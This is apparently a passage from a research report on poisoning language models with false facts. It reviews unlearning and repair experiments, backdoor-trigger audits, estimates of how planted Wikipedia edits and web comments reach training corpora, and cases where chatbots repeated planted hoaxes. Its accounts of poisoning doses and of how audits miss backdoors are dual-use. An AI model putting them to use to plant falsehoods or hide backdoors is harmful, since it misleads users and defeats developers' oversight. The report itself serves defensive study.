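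Tian and Rizoiu also tried to protect the model's ability to make decisions by adding practice on fictional tasks to the correction. In a single Gemma experiment, the model corrected with practice answered 47 of 48 factual questions correctly, but it both knew the facts and used them consistently in only 3 of 24 cases. Correction without practice did slightly better, with 7 of 24. Models that hadn't been trained on false facts failed in similar ways, so the experiment mostly shows how easily narrow training damages this ability.

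### Unlearning the false text

Unlearning trains a model away from chosen text. In its simplest form, gradient ascent, a program reverses ordinary training and adjusts the weights to make the false text less probable. Carried on for long, this can ruin the model's other answers, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on text that the model should keep. If R is the text to retain and F the text to forget, it minimises

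loss on R − loss on F

where the loss is lower when the text is more probable.

Lowering the probability of "Berlin" must raise the combined probability of other words, but not necessarily that of "Paris". Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024) show this difference in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, the earliest close comparison of repair methods. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on false claims about climate change. When asked whether humans cause climate change, the resulting model called global warming a hoax. It also made less obvious errors, such as claiming that sea level had risen only 4.2 millimetres since 1993.

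They then tried to repair the model by unlearning the false claims, by fine-tuning on true ones, and by retrieval, which found true answers to similar questions and placed them in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo classified each answer as matching a reference answer, contradicting it, or giving different but compatible information. The table's first two columns cover questions with true reference answers, and the last covers questions with false ones.

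| Model | Matches true answer | Contradicts true answer | Matches false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 59.7% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
| After false training | 31.4% | 41.6% | 37.8% |
| With retrieval | 59.4% | 22.7% | 26.4% |
| Fine-tuned on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% | 22.3% |
| Gradient difference | 41.1% | 11.2% | 16.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 44.9% | 26.4% |

Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning reduces harmful output best, and gradient difference left the fewest false answers. But it recovered only about a third of the lost matches with true answers. Nearly half of the model's answers neither matched the true answer nor contradicted it, compared with under a quarter after fine-tuning. The model had learned to avoid the false claims more than to state the true ones. That may be acceptable for a broad question about climate, but on a question with one right answer,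 a model that changes its answer from Berlin to Marseille is still wrong.

Some of the labels are also questionable. In one of the two collections Fore and colleagues used, annotators had recorded whether a statement agreed that climate change is a serious concern. The researchers turned agreement into "true" and disagreement into "false", so an exaggerated claim could count as true.

Unlearning worked here, although similar methods did poorly in earlier work on private information. Fore and colleagues suggest that their model could fall back on accurate climate information it had learned in pretraining, whereas a model trained on invented people has no other information about them. By that reasoning, a false capital of France should be easier to unlearn than a false claim about an obscure company. The method requires the false text, which Fore and colleagues had because they had planted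 it.

Correcting a planted fact through retrieval or fine-tuning requires true text on the affected subject. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the false answer can return whenever the search misses the right document. Some errors can remain even when the prompt contains the right information. When Tian and Rizoiu gave their bushfire models the correct legal distinctions, all 12 answers dropped the claim of arson arrests, but three still gave a wrong number of charges.

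### When the false text was in another language

A developer who knows the false claim may still need to know which language the model learned it in. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, trained versions of Llama 3 on articles about 100 news stories. Each story had 100 accurate articles in English and 20 articles with an invented detail, which were in a different language for each version. One invented detail was that artworks at a New York museum contained subliminal messages.

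When the false articles were in English, unlearning in English with gradient difference removed 94% of the false answers in all the languages tested. When the articles were in another language, the same method removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% in the articles' own language, so the repair would seem to have worked if it were tested only in English. Unlearning in the articles' own language removed 97% of the false answers in that language but raised the number in English by 11%.

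The researchers also tried unlearning in 20 languages they had not used for the false articles. False answers then rose by 30% in English and by 117% in languages with little training text. Unlearning in a mixture of English and the original language removed nearly all false answers in every language. Nothing in ordinary text contradicted the invented details, so these results may not fully apply to a false capital.

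### Finding the text to remove

The most thorough repair would be to remove the false documents from the corpus and train again, if the developer could find all of them. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that a developer may identify only part of the poisoned data, and that retraining on a corpus that still contains the rest brings the poisoned behaviour back. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed only 250 documents, so removing half of 500 would not stop it. Partial removal should help more with a false fact that competes with true statements. In the simple frequency calculation for pretraining, cutting 250 false sentences to 125 beside 1,000 true ones lowers the planted answer's share from 20% to 11%.

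Influence scores estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, so a developer can start from a bad answer and work back to its likely sources. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used these scores to find poisoned examples in the training data of summarization models, then applied gradient ascent to them. They report nearly 85% recovery, averaged over nine models, when 10% of the data was poisoned. The method requires the fine-tuning data. Poisoned summaries are also a different problem from a false fact, which may come from thousands of documents across a pretraining corpus.

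Other recent studies of unlearning also provide little evidence about false facts in text models. *RapidUn* (2025) suppresses science-fiction-style answers that a trigger switches on. *MUBox* (2025) tests unlearning in image classifiers, assumes their owner has already identified the poisoned data, and finds that success depends heavily on the type of attack.

*OFFSIDE* (2025) comes closer, because it tests the removal of misinformation from models that process both images and text. Its results also cast doubt on whether unlearning adds much when developers know the right answer and can train the model on it. After training on correct facts, a Qwen model that had skipped unlearning scored 9.26 for accuracy on those facts, while models first put through one of five unlearning methods scored 9.19 to 9.23. Only one of the five methods left a much lower score on the material to be forgotten.

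### Screening text and answers

Developers filter web text before training, but ordinary quality filters are unlikely to reject a fluent falsehood. "The capital of France is Berlin" has the same grammar, length and vocabulary as the true sentence. A filter that measures how predictable a text is would give a long document nearly the same score with either sentence. The invented example from the beginning used log probabilities of −0.1 for Paris and −5 for Berlin. In a document of 500 tokens, replacing Paris with Berlin once lowers the average log probability per token by about 0.01 and raises the perplexity by about 1%.

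This argument is based on how such filters work, and few experiments have tested it. Lu and Koehn simply assume that filters remove false text in English and miss it in other languages. People don't seem to be reliable filters either, since the 200 participants in Peng and colleagues' test did worse than chance at telling altered facts from real ones. Slocum and colleagues' documents looked highly artificial to a language model, so a developer might catch similar text by filtering out artificial-looking text. But such a filter would also remove accurate machine-written pages and keep false ones written by people.

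Alber and colleagues built a fact-checking filter for medicine that checks the text a model writes instead of its training text. It compares medical claims in the output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs, such as a drug and the disease it treats. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade article on the study, says the graph allows independent verification of the model's output. Another news report, *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, says the check could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content.

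That figure leaves out how many correct statements the check would also flag. False alarms matter a great deal here, because most output is accurate. Suppose that 1% of a model's medical statements are harmful, and that the check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Of every 10,000 statements, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 495 others, so about five out of six warnings would be wrong. (The 1% and 5% are invented.)

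The developer doesn't need to know which fact an attacker altered or have a clean model for comparison, but the graph must cover the subject and be correct. Medicine has large curated databases of this kind. Few people maintain one for the founding dates of small companies, though Peng and colleagues' results suggest those are easier to change. The check also leaves the false fact in the model, so it protects only the answers it is used on.

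### Searching a finished model

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested what an auditor could find with access to a model but not its training data. They built about 800 models with backdoors, using six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The auditor can examine the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger and has no clean copy of the model.

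The most successful method was a brute-force search. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the true trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a suspicious prompt never recovered the trigger.

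The search was easier than a real audit because the candidates always included the true trigger, and the researchers inserted it in the same position as in training. Many harmless tokens still looked like triggers. In one Llama model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In one Qwen model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. In another Qwen model, the true trigger ranked 345th.

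To separate backdoors from these accidental hits, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly an internal signal, such as the one for refusing a request, depends jointly on the input and the weights. A trigger tends to weaken this dependence by bypassing the signal, while an ordinary token that happens to work usually doesn't. Keeping only candidates that reduced the dependence by at least a fifth removed most of the accidental hits and almost none of the triggers. Hughes and colleagues still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

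A search for triggers can't detect a planted fact, because a planted fact has no trigger. The search also assumes that the auditor already knows what bad behaviour to look for. This is reasonable when the behaviour is compliance with harmful requests. For a false fact, the auditor would need to know, for example, that the model gives the wrong capital for France, and could then confirm it with one plain question.

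One attack in the collection resembles a planted fact. Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. Across model sizes, the most effective version at each size did so in 55% to 100% of the responses that discussed him. The researchers call this their stealthiest attack because a search over tokens would not find it, and neither would an auditor who did not already suspect the target. A planted false capital would likewise go unnoticed until someone thought to ask about that country.

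They also suggest watching scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which shifted by up to 10% in some of their models. But they measured the shift against a twin model trained on the same data without the poison, and the auditor they describe doesn't have that twin. Churina and colleagues, who planted false facts instead of backdoors, saw hardly any change on this test.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

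Developers often keep earlier versions of their models, and a version from before training on the false text can serve as a reference. General test scores are a poor basis for the comparison, because narrow training can lower them even when the text is true. After training on false text about the spleen, Tian and Rizoiu's model scored 8.0 percentage points lower on MMLU, and its correct answers in anatomy fell from 106 to 85 out of 135. A matching model trained on correct text about the spleen got only 84 right, so an auditor could not infer from the drop in anatomy that the text was false.

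Comparing a model with its original version can also miss real damage. With five worked examples before each MMLU question, the original model scored 72.07% and the model trained on a false capital for Spain scored 72.08%. But the twin trained on the true capital scored 73.24%, so the model with false training scored about 1.2 points lower than the one with truthful training.

Comparing individual answers should work better. A developer could put the same factual questions to both versions and examine only the answers that changed, without knowing in advance which fact is wrong. Someone would still have to check each change, because legitimate updates, such as the result of an election, also change answers. If the false text was already in the original pretraining corpus, both versions may give the planted answer, and the comparison would then miss it. Minder and colleagues found that comparing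 activations can point to a subject without any questions about it, but in their tests this stopped working once the training text contained enough ordinary web pages.

### What direct questions miss

Any check based on questions can miss a planted fact that its questions don't cover. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 questions mention the spleen, for example. As a rough illustration, if an auditor could ask about a million facts and one were false, a random sample of 14,042 would have a 1.4% chance of including it.

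An auditor who asks about the right fact can still miss that it was planted if the audit only compares the model's scores for the true and planted answers. Tian and Rizoiu found that this comparison would have missed ten false statements from Llama, five from Gemma and one from Qwen. It would have raised no false alarms, because none of the three models stated the true capital when the planted one had the higher score.

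Reading a model's written answers helps detect planted facts, but an auditor who uses only one wording of the question can miss them, because the wording that reveals the most false answers differs between models. After training on 128 false statements per country, the Qwen model gave 11 of 12 planted capitals when asked for a city and none when asked for a sentence about the capital. Llama gave more false answers when asked for a sentence than when asked for a city.

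A fact can also pass the direct probe and still affect decisions, as some did in the capital-guessing game. Auditors would therefore also need tasks that depend on the fact, such as the game or a briefing.

The same applies after a repair. A developer who finds the false capital by asking about it will naturally ask again after correcting it, but the correction has trained the model on that kind of statement. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models would pass such a test almost perfectly while doing no better than chance in the game. To show that false facts caused a poor result in the game, the developer would also need a matched truthful control, which is not normally available for a model poisoned by web text.

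## Evidence from the open web and from deployed chatbots

In the training experiments, researchers put the false text straight into the corpus. A web post claiming that Berlin is the capital of France enters the corpus only if a crawler collects the page and the developer's filters keep it. Two groups have estimated how often that would happen, without posting anything on live sites. Chatbots have also repeated false claims from the web to ordinary users, but in the best-known cases they probably retrieved the claims through a search rather than learning them in training.

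### False edits in copies of Wikipedia

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. But developers train on a downloaded snapshot rather than the live site. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, makes these copies of the whole encyclopedia at regular intervals. A false edit that is in an article at the moment of copying stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it a minute later.

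Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, but used the public edit history from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how long volunteers took to revert bad edits and how well an outsider could predict when an article would be copied.

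The figure is an average over articles, so it is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit to one article succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could rewrite. It is conservative in some ways, because Carlini and colleagues counted an edit as too late if it might have missed the snapshot, gave volunteers the longest plausible time to revert it, and allowed only one attempt per article. But it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users, which the researchers expect to keep a real attacker below 6.5%.

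Individual articles also differ from the average. Volunteers would probably remove a false capital from the article on France much faster than a false founding date from an article that few people read. Obscure facts, which Peng and colleagues found easier to change by training, may therefore be easier to get into a corpus too. The estimate was higher than the English figure for 22 of 35 other Wikipedias, and across all 35 it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

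Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia acknowledged it. One remedy they proposed is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections trusted volunteers make in that time. In their data, volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits in the snapshot to a fifth.

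Wikipedia has become a much smaller part of the text that models train on. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a Google model from 2018, and 1.5% of The Pile. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents. That last figure counts documents rather than words, and developers can repeat a source they trust, but the decline is still large.

Getting an edit into the snapshot is also far from enough to change a model's answer. A single false edit would give the model only one exposure to the claim, which it would soon partly forget, as in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Many other articles in the same snapshot would still give Paris as the capital.

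Carlini and colleagues examined a second weakness, which affects datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. The content at an address can change after someone compiles the list and before a developer downloads it. They searched two large image collections for signs that anyone had exploited this. In one, a single web domain fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. In the other, they found no signs. When they wrote, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. Their search covered images and is several years old, so it is weak evidence about text corpora today. Six of the datasets that list web addresses now include a digital fingerprint of each file, so developers can discard files that have changed.

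### Comments under web pages

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary web pages, many of which let visitors add comments. Graf and colleagues, whose brand experiment showed that small models can pick up a planted preference, also estimated how likely a comment is to reach a training corpus. They used pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and multiplied three probabilities:

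P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In a scan of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had signs of a comment section. The researchers also replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text, then ran a program that extracts a page's main text. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The third number combines several filters from the Dolma 3 pipeline. Rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, filters for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both. Together the filters kept about 5.5% of the pages.

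The result is 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. At 0.13%, getting 250 comments into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because Souly and colleagues had needed only that many documents to plant a backdoor. An "attempt" here means any page in the crawl, whether or not it takes comments, and only a little over 6,000 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section.

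But 250 comments contain far less text than 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents, because the comments averaged only 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, matching the 420,000 tokens in that experiment would take about 8,400 surviving comments and over six million attempts. The lowest dose that clearly shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model was similar, and overriding a well-known fact would probably take more.

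Other parts of the estimate are probably too high. The 3.4% includes every page with a comment section, whether or not a stranger can use it. In another sample, in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 such pages (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those would lower the overall figure to about 0.03%. Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of websites, so the estimate also doesn't account for spam filters or moderators who delete comments later. For a commercial developer, the estimate could be too high or too low, because it relies on one open pipeline and companies may crawl and filter differently.

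The content of the comments had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Repeatedly rewording the comments made no significant difference either. One comment that passed claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. The filters grade a page as a whole, and a sentence or two at the bottom hardly changes the grade. These results support the argument that ordinary quality filters don't detect fluent falsehoods.

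Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. That comparison assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl, so it measures how exposed the corpus is rather than what one person could achieve. Some of the text that readers see also never enters a corpus. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, because advertisements load only after a browser runs the page's programs, which the crawler doesn't do.

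Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on pages that contained different kinds of poison. Claims that one thing is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, a trigger string in 6.7%, and random characters of the kind used to train gibberish backdoors in 1.2%. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning and drops odd strings, so rewriting removes backdoors much better than it removes false claims. If a developer rewrote every page, the chance of including such a claim would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%. The test claims were matters of opinion, though, and a rewriting model might correct a factual error, such as Berlin being named as the capital of France.

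### Telling a learned falsehood from a fetched one

A chatbot's false answer can come from its weights or from a page it has just fetched, and it looks the same either way. Removing the page or adjusting the search fixes an error from a fetched page at once, but an error in the weights stays until the developer changes the model. Several checks help to tell the two apart.

| Check | Claim came from a fetched page | Claim is in the weights |
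| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask with web search switched off | It usually disappears | It remains |
| Compare the dates | The page may be newer than the training cutoff | The false text must be older than the cutoff |
| Open the cited pages | At least one usually makes the claim | No page needs to make it |
| Ask again after the page is gone | It disappears | It remains |

The most direct way to check whether a false claim comes from a model's training or from a web search is to switch search off. Anyone can run a model with published weights offline on their own computer. The programmer version of a commercial model usually searches only when the programmer asks for it, but the consumer app may search without making this obvious.

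Even when a chatbot can't search the web, a false answer doesn't prove that the model learned the falsehood from planted text. Many questions contain the claim ("Is it true that...?"), and the model may just agree. A tester can guard against this by also asking about a newly invented, unpublished claim of the same kind. If the model confirms both, it is agreeing or guessing. The invented claim serves the same purpose as a matched truthful control in a training experiment, but is much cruder.

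A model can't have learned a claim in training if the claim first appeared after its training data ends. An older claim could have come from training, from a web page the model fetched, or from both, so its date alone doesn't identify the source.

Citations are weaker evidence, because a chatbot may fetch a page that happens to agree with something it had already learned. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues also point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, so a link can have little to do with the answer it accompanies. The last check in the table has a similar weakness, because a company can block a particular answer with a filter without changing the model's weights.

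### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It described a fictional championship in South Dakota and mixed real journalists with invented ones. According to Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026), about a day later Google's AI search features and OpenAI's ChatGPT were presenting his claims as fact and citing his article. Anthropic's chatbot treated the article as a possible joke and did not repeat its claims.

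These answers came from retrieval. The chatbots linked to the page, and one day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* also describes the episode as a fault in how chatbots use live search results.

Germain's test was easy because of its subject, hot-dog contests among journalists. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data show practically no earlier searches for the topic. Hardly any other page could have contradicted Germain's, and the models had presumably learned nothing about the subject. By contrast, a search for the capital of France would return many pages that name Paris, and the model's weights would favour Paris too. The test therefore shows that chatbots can accept a single source on a subject nobody else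 has written about, but not that one page can overturn a familiar fact.

Germain's test was a joke, but the practice may be common. He told Scientific American that he began after getting a tip that people were doing the same thing all over the internet (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*).

Google and OpenAI both told the BBC that their tools can make mistakes. Google added that its systems keep 99% of search results free of spam, but this helps little when only one page answers a question. OpenAI said that it works to detect and stop attempts to manipulate its tools. Google has since revised its spam policy to explicitly include attempts to manipulate AI answers, though eWeek reports that the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced.

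Researchers can no longer use the same claim as a clean test of training. News outlets around the world have reported that the contest was invented, so web data from 2026 will probably contain more text describing it as a hoax than presenting it as real.

### A false report of the president's death

A few months later, an AI feature in the search engine DuckDuckGo generated the claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, although both were widely known to be alive. The OECD describes the incident in *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. The story came from a group on the discussion site Reddit whose members publish false stories to mislead AI systems. The OECD calls the group r/poisonai, while Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, calls it r/poison and says that it started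 in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

Sources differ on how the error arose. The OECD entry, which is partly machine-written, appears to attribute it to a hallucination influenced by poisoned training data. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports that the chatbot took its information from Reddit and has since stopped presenting the story as true. Both details fit retrieval better than poisoned training data, since a chatbot that cites Reddit has probably just fetched the content from there.

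The dates support the same conclusion but don't prove it. The group began in January and the OECD entry is from June, which leaves less than six months to crawl and filter the group's posts, then train and release a model. That would be quick but possible. The answer's disappearance is also weaker evidence than it seems, because DuckDuckGo could have blocked the answer wherever it came from. Asking the underlying model the same question without search would have been much more informative.

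A few posts could apparently outweigh what every model has learned about the president, whereas in the hot-dog test nothing contradicted the false page. The posts could do this because a model's training covers the world only as it was before the cutoff, and a death may have happened since. An AI search feature has to let web pages override the model on anything that may have changed, but it has no such reason to let them override it on the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues' false claims about events after the cutoff were easy to plant for a similar reason.

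Crawlers may still collect the group's posts for later models. If they do, the training data will also contain much more text in which Trump is alive after the date of his supposed death, including news reports about the hoax.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian propaganda websites. The network targets 49 countries in dozens of languages and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a text on NewsGuard's audit in the AI Incident Database. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites traffic data that put one of them at fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, inferred that the network's real audience was AI systems and named the tactic "LLM grooming".

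In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Many writers took this as evidence of poisoned training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots.

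The audit can't show that the chatbots learned the false claims in training, because several of them could search the web. Sorting the results by the date of each story would have helped. A chatbot in use in March 2025 is very unlikely to have trained on a story from February 2025, so a false answer about it almost certainly came from a search or from the question itself. But the chatbot could have learned a story from 2022 in training.

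Even if a chatbot repeated a falsehood with search switched off, the falsehood would be hard to trace to this network. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A model could have learned the same claim from those original sources.

### The academic reply

Alyukov and colleagues tested a different explanation, which they call data voids. These are subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly poor ones. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok-2, all since superseded. They entered every prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers.

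Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Whether an answer included such a link depended strongly on the kind of prompt. The number of answers in the table is calculated from 32 answers per prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Narrow claims from Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |
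| Well-known, widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots would link to Pravda sites in response to all kinds of prompts. They found such links only in answers about obscure subjects, such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia, where a search may find little besides the Pravda story. Nearly all of the links came from Copilot.

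This is good evidence about retrieval, and it agrees with the hot-dog test. It is much weaker evidence about training, because a model that has learned a falsehood can state it without a link. A planted fact would show up in the false answers, and only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim. That leaves 17 to explain. Based on the paper's percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot supplied nearly all the links. Pravda pages filling a gap in the search results therefore explain most of the links, but not most of the false answers.

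The other 17 could have come from different websites, from the weights, or from a chatbot agreeing with the claim in the prompt. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely because several chatbots supported the same falsehoods, which they would hardly have made up independently. But all the chatbots received the same prompts, and a prompt that mentions a false claim could lead several of them to agree with it. The researchers used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots to get the responses a normal user would get. Repeating the prompts without search, and also testing newly invented claims, would have distinguished between these explanations.

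Part of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from how the answers were counted. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, for not publishing the full set, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their own counting rule may be generous to the chatbots. About ten of the answers with Pravda links described the reports as conflicting, and the researchers did not count these as support. Including them would raise the share from 5% to about 7%.

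The choice of questions could matter more than either rule. All 416 answers come from 13 prompts, so changing one or two prompts might have changed the result considerably. When the researchers repeated a prompt, Gemini's verdict on the false claim differed in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. A tester who asks Gemini only once could easily miss a false answer or mistake a rare one for a typical one.

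Data voids and deliberate seeding can also occur together. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, distinguishes direct attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that spread through fringe websites until those systems pick them up, without anyone having aimed the stories at them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the Pravda network doesn't target gaps in coverage in particular, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps even without trying to, and a user who asks about one of those subjects will get the same false answer as if the network had targeted it.

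A gap can close once reliable sources cover the story. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that, in an informal test from November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's prompts and linked to fact-checkers. One prompt was about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump, and the other was about President Zelenskyy banning Trump's social network. If the earlier falsehoods came from searches, fact-checks that appeared after the audit would be enough to explain the change, though newer models might also have handled the prompts better. The fact-checks would not have changed a falsehood in a model's weights, but a chatbot that finds a fact-check when it searches may well not repeat the falsehood.
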